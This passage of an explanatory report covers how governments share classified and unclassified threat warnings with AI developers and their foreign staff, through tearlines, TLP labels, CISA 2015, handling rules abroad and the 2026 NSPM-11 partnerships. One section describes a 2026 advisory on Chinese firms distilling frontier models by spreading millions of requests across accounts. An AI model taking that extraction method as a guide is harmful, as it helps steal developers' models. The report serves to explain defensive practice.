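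The same Justice Department guidance makes it harder to keep a ready list of every employee's nationality. It advises employers to check export status only for workers whose jobs involve controlled items and to keep those records apart from Form I-9, which shows that someone may work in the United States. The documents employees choose to show for that form often do not reveal their citizenship. A developer that received an order like Anthropic's might therefore have to start asking its staff for passports immediately.

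Section 1324b covers hiring, recruitment and dismissal, so leaving an existing employee out of one briefing carries less legal risk than refusing to hire that person. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers those decisions and also promotion, training and other treatment at work. It treats nationality as part of race and protects foreign employees whatever their visa.

The Equality Act also has exceptions that let an employer discriminate by nationality when legislation or arrangements approved by a minister require it, or when doing so is a proportionate way to safeguard national security. A London office that followed a British caveat on instructions from the British government would probably be covered. An American NOFORN marking is not British law, so an office that moved British staff off a project because of one would have to justify the move as a proportionate national security measure.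 Excluding them from a single meeting would be easier to defend than transferring them permanently.

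## How is secret intelligence rewritten for wider release?

An agency can avoid most problems with citizenship and clearances by removing the secrets from a warning before sending it. It usually does this by writing a tearline, a version that gives the substance of a report without revealing how the agency learned it. The name comes from paper reports, which had the shareable text below a line where an official could tear the page. With an unclassified tearline, the developer's head of security could brief her deputy in London and the Indian engineer in her own office, unless the agency had set another limit.

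### What writers remove and what they must keep

ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012), or ICD 209, sets out the procedure for rewriting secret intelligence for wider release. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), or ICD 208, adds standards for analysis that an agency sends to outside readers. Both directives were apparently still in force as of October 2022, since ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes them alongside a directive implementing a presidential order from that month.

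Under ICD 209, a tearline must have looser restrictions than the original report and, "when possible", a lower classification, so it can still be secret. The tearline of a TOP SECRET//SI//NOFORN report might be SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR, which would help British officials but not a company without clearances. Only an unclassified version can go to a developer's whole security team.

Writers remove anything that identifies a sensitive source, a method or an operation. They may also leave out several broader categories, including counterintelligence information, sensitive compartmented information and another government's information if that government has set specific restrictions. These exceptions could cover much of what an AI developer needs. A warning about foreign spies is often counterintelligence information, and one based on intercepted messages is usually compartmented. The directive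 allows agencies to omit such material but does not require them to, so what the company learns depends largely on how much the originator wants it to know.

The rewritten version must be consistent with the original. ICD 208 applies this rule to confidence levels and expressions of probability as well as facts. An agency can leave out information when it writes for a company, but it cannot change "probably" to "certainly" to get the company's attention.

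### A four-sentence report and its tearline

Suppose the American agency's report on the San Francisco developer reads as follows:

> TOP SECRET//SI//NOFORN
>
> (TS//SI//NF) Two officers of a foreign intelligence service exchanged messages on November 12 that show the service plans to copy the developer's unreleased model before December 20.
>
> (TS//SI//NF) One officer wrote that an engineer in the developer's London office had agreed to install a remote-access tool on a server.
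>
> (S//REL TO USA, FVEY) The service will probably move the stolen files through the 400 internet addresses in the attached list.
>
> (TS//SI//NF) The agency has moderate confidence in this report because earlier messages between the same officers proved accurate, but it does not know whether the tool is in place.

A version for the whole security team might read:

> UNCLASSIFIED
>
> A foreign intelligence service plans to copy an unreleased model from the company in the coming weeks. It intends to use a remote-access tool on one of the company's servers. It will probably move the stolen files through a group of internet addresses, including the 150 in the attached list. The agency has moderate confidence in this warning and does not know whether the tool is in place.

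The first sentence no longer mentions the messages or the day the officers sent them. With that date, the foreign service could work out which of its channels the Americans were reading. The December 20 deadline could be just as revealing if it appeared in only one message, but the developer needs it to know how long to keep extra staff on duty.

The change to the second sentence does the most damage. Very few people know about the engineer's agreement, so any reference to a disloyal employee might show the foreign service that someone had read its messages. A warning to the whole team might also reach the engineer. The new sentence is accurate, but its readers will probably look for an outside hacker and might ask the engineer to check the server.

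The agency could limit this damage by telling the head of security about the engineer in a separate classified briefing, if it could clear her in time. She would then have to keep the engineer away from the server without telling her London deputy why.

The shorter list of addresses reflects another rule in ICD 208. When similar information of similar credibility exists at several classification levels, writers should use the least classified version. Suppose security companies have already published 150 of the addresses. The agency can list those without pointing to the intercepts, but the service can still use the other 250. Even the short list reveals which published addresses the agency has connected to this plot.

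The last sentence keeps the agency's level of confidence but drops the reason for it, so a developer deciding whether to shut down its research servers for a week has to take the assessment on trust. If the agency had shared the intercept before evaluating it, ICD 209 would have required it to describe the source's credibility as "undetermined" or "potentially credible" and to add any context it could safely share. Agencies must also tell recipients promptly if their view of a source changes.

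### Who approves the wording

The originator rewrites the intelligence as a tearline, a version of the report that can be shared more widely. Threat reports should generally include tearlines from the start. Reports marked ORCON must include them, except for certain products such as National Intelligence Estimates and the president's daily brief. If a report has no tearline, or its tearline omits something useful, another intelligence agency can ask the originator to write one. The developer would again have to go through the FBI or another agency.

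ODNI gives originators seven calendar days to answer a routine tearline request, or 24 hours if there is an imminent or immediate threat to Americans or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure. The originator must still approve every word of an urgent tearline, which is not required for an emergency release. Agencies settle disagreements over the wording much as they do for foreign releases. The requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency before the matter goes to the Director of National Intelligence.

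One provision of ICD 209 is more favorable to companies. An agency must issue an unclassified tearline if it has unevaluated threat information that identifies a specific U.S. person, a domestic target, a location in the United States or a method of attack. American intelligence rules generally count a company incorporated in the United States as a U.S. person, so a raw report that named the San Francisco developer should qualify. A report of a plan to sabotage only the data center in Australia fits less well, because the provision concerns domestic threats. ICD 209 also lets agencies leave counterintelligence and compartmented information out of tearlines but does not explain how the duty applies to that information, so an agency could cite the duty to justify warning the developer or the exceptions to justify not doing so.

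### Unclassified information that foreigners may not see

A document may still be closed to foreign employees after its classification is removed. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. Recipients do not need a clearance, but sharing it with them must serve a lawful government purpose. The agency that designates the information can add limits, including NOFORN and REL TO.

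If the tearline were marked CUI//NOFORN, the American head of security could read it without a clearance, but her foreign colleagues could not. Marking it CUI//REL TO USA, GBR would allow release to Britain, but only through official channels, as with a classified report.

These markings work best when a contract or other agreement binds the recipient to follow them. An AI developer with no government work may have no such agreement, so the rules encourage agencies to arrange one before sharing the information, where feasible. Adding NOFORN to an unclassified warning removes much of the advantage of rewriting it, at least for a company that relies on foreign staff, such as a night shift in London.

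### The Traffic Light Protocol

Many cyber warnings also carry a color from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a labeling scheme run by FIRST, an international association of security teams. FIRST released version 2.0 in August 2022, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023). The new version replaced the label TLP:WHITE with TLP:CLEAR and added TLP:AMBER+STRICT.

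| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it directly, such as those at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the organization and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

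None of the labels refers to citizenship. AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the recipient's organization, which FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines as a group with "a common affiliation by formal membership" whose members follow common policies. A company with staff in San Francisco, London and Tokyo can meet that definition, so the head of security could send an AMBER+STRICT warning to her British deputy, the Indian engineer and a colleague in Japan, as long as each needed it.

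She could not send it to the manager of the Australian data center, because he works for the firm that owns the building. A plain AMBER label probably would not help. FIRST defines clients as people or entities that receive cybersecurity services from the organization, but here the data center's owner sells a service to the developer. The manager might qualify if the developer's security team also protected the owner's network. Otherwise the developer would have to ask the source for permission, even if its most valuable models were running in the building.

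It is sometimes unclear who belongs to an organization under AMBER+STRICT. A contractor from a staffing agency may sit with the security team every day and follow the developer's policies without being a formal member of the company. A subsidiary that sets its own security policies may count as a separate organization. FIRST also allows "organization" to cover all members of an information-sharing organization, so an AMBER+STRICT warning addressed to a group of AI developers might reach every company in it. A careful sender would name the intended companies in the warning.

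TLP cannot override a government marking. If a document carries both CUI//NOFORN and TLP:AMBER+STRICT, the deputy in London still may not see it.

### What the 2015 act requires

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires the government to promote the sharing of cyber threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as a list of hostile addresses. The U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* directs four officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, to issue procedures. These must promote the timely sharing of classified indicators with company representatives who have appropriate clearances, and of indicators that "may be declassified" and shared with companies at an unclassified level.

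Both duties are subject to the protection of classified information and of intelligence sources and methods. The act does not give anyone at the developer a security clearance or require the agency to declassify any particular address. If the agency decides that releasing the remaining 250 addresses would expose its source, the act does not require it to release them.

The resulting procedures, *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ, 2016), encourage agencies to "downgrade, declassify, sanitize or make use of tearlines". Originators keep their authority over classification, and ORCON still applies.

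The procedures also describe several ways to get technical details to companies. The FBI can use temporary clearances, like those it gave bank staff in 2013, to share specific classified indicators as well as briefings. It also works with other agencies to declassify technical details for its FLASH reports, which are meant for immediate use, and contextual details for its Private Industry Notifications. Both are unclassified, but the FBI sends them only to authorized recipients over secure channels.

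Under another program, DHS gave indicators based on classified information to approved commercial security providers, which used them to protect customers in the United States. A developer that hired one of these providers could benefit from the indicators even if none of its employees had a security clearance.

ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ also tell agencies to notify any organization that they know or reasonably expect will be affected by an attack. Officials can decide not to if a warning might harm an operation, or if they lack the resources or a secure way to communicate, but they must record the reason. A developer might never learn that officials had considered warning it.

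The fastest channel for the address list would be Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends indicators directly to participants' security software. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that an indicator in this system may come from a classified operation as long as the indicator itself is unclassified. The developer's software could start looking for the addresses at once, but the staff might not know that the addresses were linked to a plot against their company.

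### A law on short extensions

The act expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, but only through January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). After a gap of a few days, President Trump signed a further extension on February 3, which ran to September 30, according to the firm's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then pushed the date to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). In early December 2026, the act was in force but about to expire unless Congress renewed it.

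Only the House version of the annual defense bill would renew the act for ten years, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has been the main obstacle. He wants any long-term renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech. His party lost the Senate in November, so he will give up the chairmanship in January 2027.

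A lapse affects companies' sharing more than it affects tearlines. ICD 209 is three years older than the act, and intelligence agencies can keep writing tearlines without the act. The Congressional Research Service thinks expiry may not affect the technical system behind Automated Indicator Sharing, which DHS began to develop under earlier powers. But companies would lose the act's protection from antitrust and other liability when they share indicators with one another or with the government. If the San Francisco developer wanted to give a competitor the 150 addresses during a lapse, its lawyers might advise it to wait.

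Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing, though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. That might matter to AI developers, many of which are newer to this kind of sharing than banks or power companies.

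The act does not specifically address AI, so its protection is less certain for developers who share information about distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. A customer who sends a model millions of questions may not have broken into any system. Daniel said he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would "absolutely" add definitions for threats such as distillation attacks.

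The act also gives handling labels some legal weight. A company that receives an indicator under the act must comply with any lawful restrictions the sender has placed on its use or further sharing. TLP is voluntary, but a developer that ignored an AMBER+STRICT label on a shared list of addresses might violate the act.

### The April and September 2026 advisories

The simplest way to reach every office is to publish the warning, as the NSA, CISA and the FBI did with their distillation advisory of September 8, 2026. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists the advisory as TLP:CLEAR. WaterISAC is a security group for water utilities, so a warning about AI companies can reach other industries under that label.

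The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. According to MeriTalk, the targets included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called the practice the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

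The advisory is unusually specific for a public document. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and explains how the companies disguised their requests. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes one technique, which was to spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms. A developer that examined each account separately might miss such a campaign, so the description gives its staff a reason to compare accounts.

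In April 2026, American agencies joined British, Australian and other agencies in a warning about covert networks linked to China. Attackers typically build such networks from hacked routers and other devices, and route their traffic through them to hide its origin. They can switch to new devices as defenders block the old ones, so a list of hostile addresses may soon be out of date. The threat is much broader than distillation, because attackers can use a covert network against almost any organization with an internet connection.

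Only the three American agencies issued the September advisory. It was marked TLP:CLEAR, so anyone could read and share it, and the allies may still have seen the intelligence behind it. The developer's deputy in London could read both warnings in full. But British agencies had signed only the first, so he might have to take questions about the second to the American agencies, probably through his colleagues in San Francisco.

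## How can a warning reach offices and data centers abroad?

A developer can email a public advisory to all its offices, but American rules restrict both who can read a classified report and in which buildings. Even an American with the right clearance needs an approved place to read it abroad. The developer's staff must then act on the warning without revealing to the attacker that they have been monitored.

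### Where an American company may keep secrets abroad

The Code of Federal Regulations allows a cleared contractor in the United States to keep classified documents on its own premises in approved safes, vaults or specially built rooms. Abroad, the contractor may store them only under US government control, so the developer could not keep the report in its own London vault, even if that vault were an exact copy of the one in San Francisco.

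The government takes charge of any classified material that a contractor's employee needs abroad. The Code of Federal Regulations allows storage at an American embassy or consulate, a US military facility, or another site occupied by a US government organization. The material must travel through government channels, addressed to the embassy or base. *Contractor Operations Abroad*, a chapter of a government security handbook, makes officials there responsible for receiving, storing and controlling the material.

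An American engineer posted to London could therefore read a SECRET//NOFORN report at the US embassy, as long as she needed it for a specified classified contract. If the contract required it, she could take the report out for the day. A security official would first check that she had written authority to have it, brief her on how to handle it and have her sign a receipt. She would have to return it by the end of working hours, so it would be locked in the embassy if an intruder set off alarms at 2 a.m.

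The rules are especially strict about foreign subsidiaries. A contractor's employee may not store classified information there. The subsidiary can hold classified American information only after the United States has transferred it to the host government, with written authorization. If the parent company sends an American to the subsidiary to work on a host-government contract, the host country's laws govern her access to classified information. At a British subsidiary, for example, she might need British permission to read an American report.

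These rules cover contractors. If the developer had no classified contract, an agency could still invite the engineer to the embassy for a one-time briefing.

### How a report reaches a cleared allied site

If the London office does classified work for the British government and has a British facility clearance, an American agency could send it a releasable report through the British government, provided the originator agreed.

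The developer would find it much harder to send its own copy from San Francisco. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, both governments must approve the channel, and the United States must keep control of the report until officially transferring it to a British government representative. DCSA would advise the developer and appoint an American representative to oversee the handover.

A cleared employee could carry the report by hand if it was classified no higher than Secret and DCSA gave permission. The company would have to notify the agency at least five working days before the trip. The courier could not leave the report in a hotel safe, and could open the envelope on the way only if customs or other officials required it. DCSA's *International Transfers* describes a separate government courier service for Top Secret material.

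An encrypted link would suit a list of hostile addresses better. Before the warning arrived, the company would need a secure communications plan approved by the security authorities and a computer system authorized for classified material. Even if the two governments had a general security agreement, the warning would still need a release decision, because such agreements neither commit governments to share secrets nor authorize their release.

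The British deputy could also travel to San Francisco to see the report. His government would request a classified visit, normally through its embassy, and an American agency could approve the request, deny it or decline to decide. If the agency approved the visit, it would tell the developer what to disclose. The developer could not tell him how much access he had or what limits the agency had set, so he might not know what his colleagues were leaving out of the briefing.

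If a visit does not support a US government program, the agency declines to decide on it. A visit to discuss threats to commercial research servers could easily be one of these. The developer could then go ahead only if it had an export authorization for the information and the British government had vouched for the deputy.

### Acting without revealing the source

Once the right person has the report, the originator may still want a say in how that person uses it. British officials use the term "action on" for a step that could reveal the intelligence behind it, and the originator has to approve such a step in advance.

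An official account of how this works comes from a terrorism case. In August 1998, a car bomb in Omagh, Northern Ireland, killed 29 people and two unborn children. Ten years later, a BBC program alleged that GCHQ had failed to pass vital intercepts to the police, and the prime minister asked Sir Peter Gibson, the intelligence services commissioner, to investigate.

Gibson's *Review of Intercepted Intelligence in Relation to the Omagh Bombing* (2009) described the procedure without using the term "action on". GCHQ sent its intelligence to the headquarters of the Royal Ulster Constabulary, then Northern Ireland's police force, and to the southern office of Special Branch, the force's intelligence arm. Officers there could not pass it on freely, even to colleagues in Special Branch. They needed GCHQ's permission to use a "sanitised" version for a particular action, and GCHQ had to approve the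 wording.

Gibson concluded that GCHQ had shared any relevant intercepts promptly and that they could not have prevented the bombing. But Special Branch also had telephone numbers from an intelligence operation, and it did not give the detectives any of these numbers when it briefed them on August 20 and September 9. In *The RUC handling of certain intelligence* (2014), the Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland found that the detectives had to spend substantial resources analyzing related records as a result. The Ombudsman considered Special Branch's caution reasonable, given how its officers understood the law and GCHQ's conditions.

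GCHQ had not refused to release the numbers. According to Gibson, the records showed that Special Branch never asked GCHQ for permission to share more of its material more widely. The case is old and concerns a police force, but a company could make the same mistake if a security manager assumes that an agency will refuse and so never asks whether an engineer can have the one detail he needs.

Leaving out context can also delay action. On August 20, Special Branch gave the lead detective the identities of suspects but did not explain what part each had played. He decided the information was not "actionable". Police made 14 arrests in late September, after Special Branch provided more detail. The Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland thought the police could have pursued the suspects much sooner, but found no record of the detective's reasons.

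American rules can have a similar effect. If the NSA marks a report ORCON, the head of security needs the agency's permission to show it to anyone new, including an engineer who wants to know why he is replacing a part. The Code of Federal Regulations also bars contractors from using a foreign government's information for any purpose other than the one it was provided for without that government's written consent. If GCHQ gave the developer a tip to help it watch an intruder, the developer might need a second approval to use the tip to shut the intruder out.

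These American rules limit who can read the intelligence and what it can be used for, while GCHQ's procedure in Northern Ireland covered the specific action and the wording that accompanied it. An action that serves the agreed purpose can still expose a source, so a careful manager would describe her plan to the agency before acting.

A manager may know why a system has to change when the engineer who will change it does not. She can order the work without giving the reason, but the order may reveal it. For example, an order to reinstall software on the machines updated on March 3 shows the engineer what the agency has discovered, while reinstalling it on every machine gives away little. An engineer who doesn't know the reason may also put off work that looks pointless or skip machines he considers unimportant.

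### One report and six people

Suppose the NSA discovers how a foreign intelligence service breaks into the small controllers that data center staff use to restart and update servers remotely. The service installs altered firmware, the software built into the hardware, through the manufacturer's update system. The NSA also learns that the service plans to start with a data center in Norway where the San Francisco developer rents capacity. The developer uses the same controllers in Australia and in the American machines that run a model for the Pentagon, so officials accept that the developer needs to know.

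Six people could help:

- The American head of security in San Francisco now has a Secret clearance and works at a cleared site.
- A Canadian engineer works in the same office.
- Her British deputy works in London and has a British clearance.
- An American engineer with a Secret clearance has moved to London and still works on the Pentagon contract.
- The Australian manager runs the data center in Australia.
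- A Norwegian contractor maintains the servers in Norway.

The Australian and the Norwegian work for the companies that own the buildings. For a fair comparison, suppose each man's government has cleared him and his site for Secret material, and Britain has cleared the London office.

The NSA writes three versions of the warning. The NOFORN version contains everything. The version marked SECRET//REL TO USA, FVEY names the foreign service and the Norwegian target but omits how the NSA learned of the plan. The third version is unclassified and labeled TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which limits it to the recipient's organization. It gives the controller's model number and instructions for finding and removing the altered firmware but doesn't mention Norway or the foreign service.

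| Person | SECRET//NOFORN | SECRET//REL TO USA, FVEY | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in San Francisco | Yes. The NSA approves and sends it to the company's cleared site. | Yes, by the same route and with the same approval. | Yes, directly from the NSA. |
| Canadian in San Francisco | No. | Not through the company. Canada could brief him if the NSA agreed. | Yes, from the head of security, with no further approval under the label. |
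| Briton in London | No. | Yes, from the British government at the cleared office. The NSA and British officials approve. | Yes, from the head of security, with no further approval under the label. |
| American in London | Yes, at the US embassy. The NSA approves, and embassy officials control the copy. | Yes, by the same route and with the same approvals. | Yes, from the head of security, with no further approval under the label. |
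| Australian site manager | No. | Yes, from the Australian government at his cleared site. The NSA and Australian officials approve. | Only if the NSA lets the developer share it with his employer. |
| Norwegian contractor | No. | No, unless the NSA adds Norway to the list. Norway could then pass it on if the NSA and Norwegian officials agreed. | Only if the NSA lets the developer share it with his employer. |

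The NOFORN version excludes four of the six people, including both who work at the threatened data centers, because they are not U.S. citizens. The American in London meets the citizenship requirement, but only the embassy can hold her copy, and she may not explain the report to the British deputy when she gets back to her desk.

Britain and Canada are both on the release list. The British deputy can receive the REL TO version of the report more than 5,000 miles away, because Britain has cleared him and his office and so has a way to deliver it. The Canadian may be unable to read it even if he sits a few feet from it, because he works at an American site and a limited access authorization would not cover intelligence. His own government could in theory brief him, but the developer could get him the unclassified version much faster.

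Employment matters most under AMBER+STRICT, so the Australian and the Norwegian do not qualify to receive the warning, even though they have physical access to the machines. Their Secret clearances make no difference because the warning is unclassified.

The developer's Pentagon contract could create another difficulty, because the Code of Federal Regulations bars contractors from giving foreign persons "non-public" US government information unless a contract specifically provides for it. Read literally, the ban could cover an AMBER+STRICT warning and stop the head of security from forwarding it to her Canadian and British colleagues. The ban appears in a section on protecting classified information in international programs, so it probably was not meant for a warning the NSA sent outside the contract. The NSA could remove the doubt by stating in the warning that the developer's foreign employees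 may have it. A developer without a classified contract would not face this question.

### Why Norway differs from Australia

Norway and Australia are both American allies. NOFORN excludes both, and AMBER+STRICT treats their two data centers the same way. They differ only under the REL TO version, because Norway, unlike Australia, is not in the Five Eyes.

The NSA has already agreed to release the report to the Australian government and only has to decide whether that government may share it with a company. For Norway, it has to make both decisions. It could mark the report REL TO USA, FVEY, NOR, and would have a strong case for this because the foreign service plans to start in Norway. Until the NSA does so, the contractor's Norwegian clearance does not help him.

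The United States could also release the report to NATO, which includes Norway but not Australia. An American official would first have to authorize the release in writing. A US organization at NATO would then put the report into the alliance's channels, and registries in the member countries would distribute it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, citizens of a NATO country may have access to NATO classified information if their government provides a NATO clearance certificate and they have received a NATO security briefing.

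Sharing through NATO would be a roundabout way to warn one data center. NATO has 32 members, so an originator worried about exposing a source would probably prefer to add one country to the release list. Contractors who receive NATO information also need approval to pass it on outside their own facility.

AI developers also have offices in France and Germany, which belong to NATO like Norway, and in Ireland, Switzerland, Japan and South Korea, which do not. The United States would normally have to approve a release to each of the non-NATO countries separately. It may already have security agreements with some of these countries, but the Code of Federal Regulations does not list U.S. partners because some of them want their agreements kept confidential.

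Britain's arrangements are also hard for outsiders to assess. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *International Partnerships* (2023) discusses the Five Eyes and Europe in separate chapters and notes that Britain has other partnerships it does not name. A country outside the Five Eyes may therefore receive more intelligence than the published rules suggest.

Britain and Australia also have defense trade treaties with the United States that let American companies send certain military equipment and technical data to approved recipients in those countries without an export license. The treaties cover joint operations, cooperative defense programs and other government projects, so a warning to a commercial data center would rarely qualify. The American industrial security rules include no similar treaty exemption for Norway.

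If the developer planned to run the Pentagon's model in Norway, it could try to make the data center's owner a classified subcontractor. DCSA's *FAQs* tells companies to have the agency verify a foreign firm's clearance and storage before they award it a classified subcontract. The developer would also need permission to disclose the information, and the subcontract would cover only what the work required. For a site that runs only commercial models, the unclassified warning is more practical.

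### Getting the controllers fixed

The head of security asks the NSA to let her share the AMBER+STRICT version with the owners of the Australian and Norwegian data centers. The NSA agrees and reissues the warning, naming both companies as permitted recipients and confirming that the developer's foreign employees may read it. That afternoon, the Norwegian contractor receives the same instructions as everyone else.

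He still does not know that his site is the first target. The head of security wants him to cut its controllers off from the update system that night, but if the Norwegian site did this alone, the foreign service might suspect a leak. She proposes that Norway go first along with part of the Australian site and two American ones. Her message to all four would say only that the developer is checking its controllers in groups because of the attached warning. This is true and does not single out Norway.

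The NSA approves the plan and the wording. The contractor disconnects the controllers from the update system, compares their firmware with a clean copy and finds altered versions on eleven of them. He can tell his employer and the Norwegian authorities what he found without asking the NSA, because his own company made the discovery. The AMBER+STRICT label still applies to the instructions that led him to the altered firmware.

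## What do governments share with AI developers today?

American intelligence agencies work with AI companies to counter foreign spies. The NSA confirmed this on December 8, 2026, without naming the companies or describing what it gives them. Public documents and press reports reveal more about what developers tell the government than about what it tells them.

The table shows the main American channels. The two presidential directives behind most of them do not mention developers' foreign employees or overseas subsidiaries.

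| Channel | What a developer could receive | Classification | Who may take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA partnerships | Threat intelligence and help with vetting staff and protecting data centers | Not specified | "Willing" companies |
| Tests of advanced models | Assessments of the models' hacking abilities | The testing process is classified, but it is unclear whether the assessments are | Developers that volunteer |
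| Gold Eagle | Software flaws and fixes | Apparently unclassified | AI developers, software makers and infrastructure operators |
| AI information-sharing center (planned) | Information about threats to AI security | Not yet known | Not yet known |

### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the main instruction on sharing, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to help secure "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", including against distillation.

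The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping vet staff, and improving the physical and cyber security of data centers. Agencies and companies may also do security research together, stage mock attacks on AI systems, or arrange technical support of the kind defense contractors receive.

The section required agencies to develop partnerships but let them choose the content, so a joint exercise that shared no intelligence might satisfy it. Companies are free to decline, as the law firm Crowell points out in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The memorandum sets no classification level for what agencies share, and it neither relaxes the clearance rules nor overrides an originator's control over release.

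The deadline passed on October 3, and there is no known public list of partners.

The word "America's" makes it somewhat unclear whether the section covers foreign sites. A model that the developer trained in California is plainly American technology, and arguably remains so when the London office holds a copy. Google DeepMind's work in London is harder to classify, because the laboratory is British and its owner is American. The offer to protect data centers covers "our Nation's" sites, which on an ordinary reading excludes the one in Australia. But nothing in the section limits partnerships to American companies or forbids an agency from helping a foreign office, as long as the agency follows the usual release rules.

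Help with vetting job applicants could be as valuable to a company as a technical warning, but the memorandum does not explain what the help would involve. Agencies might teach a company what to look for in an application. They might also check applicants' names against secret records. Even a one-word answer from such a check would give the company intelligence about a person, so an official would have to approve its release. For an applicant in London, the most useful records would probably be British, so Britain would also have to agree. Passing the check would not give an applicant a security clearance. A company that ran the check only on foreign applicants could face discrimination claims.

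Section 4(e) makes foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness a priority for intelligence collection and analysis. It also requires the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for working with allies and sharing the findings "as appropriate", but sets no deadline. An analysis of how a Chinese company copied American models could reach the British government this way. But the section doesn't cover spies inside AI companies, and it provides for sharing with allies and partners, not with their companies. A laboratory in London would see the analysis only if the United States let Britain pass it on.

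### Companies that fall out with the government

The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. Section 3(b) lets agencies grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include threat intelligence sharing.

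Such an exception could matter to a developer because a company that lost its last classified contract would also lose its easiest basis for receiving secret warnings. The exception would preserve the contract but would not authorize the release of any particular report. Agency heads must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, but they do not have to publish it.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on some military uses of its models, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA nevertheless secured its own exemptions and was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally in August. It is not publicly known whether those arrangements rely on section 3(b).

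### What the memorandum replaced

NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security (NSM-25), published as the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Biden White House said NSM-25 directed agencies to give AI developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. By that description, NSM-25 created a firmer duty to share than NSPM-11, which makes sharing threat intelligence optional but provides for a wider range of help.

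The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* criticized NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and for making the military dependent on single suppliers, not for warning developers about threats. But NSPM-11 rescinded the guidance associated with the memorandum as well as the memorandum itself, so any agencies that had written procedures for warning developers under NSM-25 may have had to issue them again.

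A classified annex to NSPM-11 was due by September 3. It could contain detailed rules on what developers may receive and on their foreign staff, so the public text is weak evidence of how much agencies share.

### The NSA's security center

The NSA's AI Security Center, through which the agency is supposed to run its partnerships, is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Its web page uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the agency used to write AI. The center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which handles much of the agency's work with companies.

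Its stated mission is to promote secure AI in "National Security Systems and the Defense Industrial Base", meaning sensitive government networks and defense contractors, which don't include a developer's commercial research servers. But elsewhere on the page, the NSA describes a broader goal of defending the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry. It also wants to counter weaknesses that affect American allies, although helping an ally is different from briefing a developer's staff in that country.

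Section 4(c) could close this gap by allowing support similar to what defense contractors get. The NSA already offers those contractors free services, including a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites, scans of their internet-facing systems, and non-public threat intelligence. An AI developer without a defense contract could benefit from all of these. The filter would be especially useful to a company with foreign staff, because it can block a hostile address without anyone at the company knowing why the address is listed.

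Some developers already have closer ties to the government. According to the White House fact sheet, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight leading AI companies in May 2026 to put their technology on its classified networks. Such work usually requires staff with security clearances, so officials can probably brief someone at these companies, at least about threats to the military systems.

A few developers' employees even work inside an intelligence agency. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had about half a dozen engineers at the NSA, according to Gizmodo's *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic*. Their work included adapting the company's models for particular uses. They presumably have clearances and may see intelligence that their jobs require. But an engineer who read about a plot against Anthropic could not tell the company's security team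 without permission.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency was having "a lot of conversations" with industry, especially with the most advanced developers. He mainly described what the NSA hoped to get, saying, "We want access to all the models." Defense One noted that he did not name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model.

The December 8 statement is the clearest public confirmation that the NSA also helps to defend these companies. According to Lotz, the agency said it was collaborating with the laboratories so that "we can collectively defend against that threat". The NSA did not mention classified briefings, clearances or staff abroad, so the collaboration could involve anything from secret reports on named spies to general security advice.

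### Secret talks about encryption

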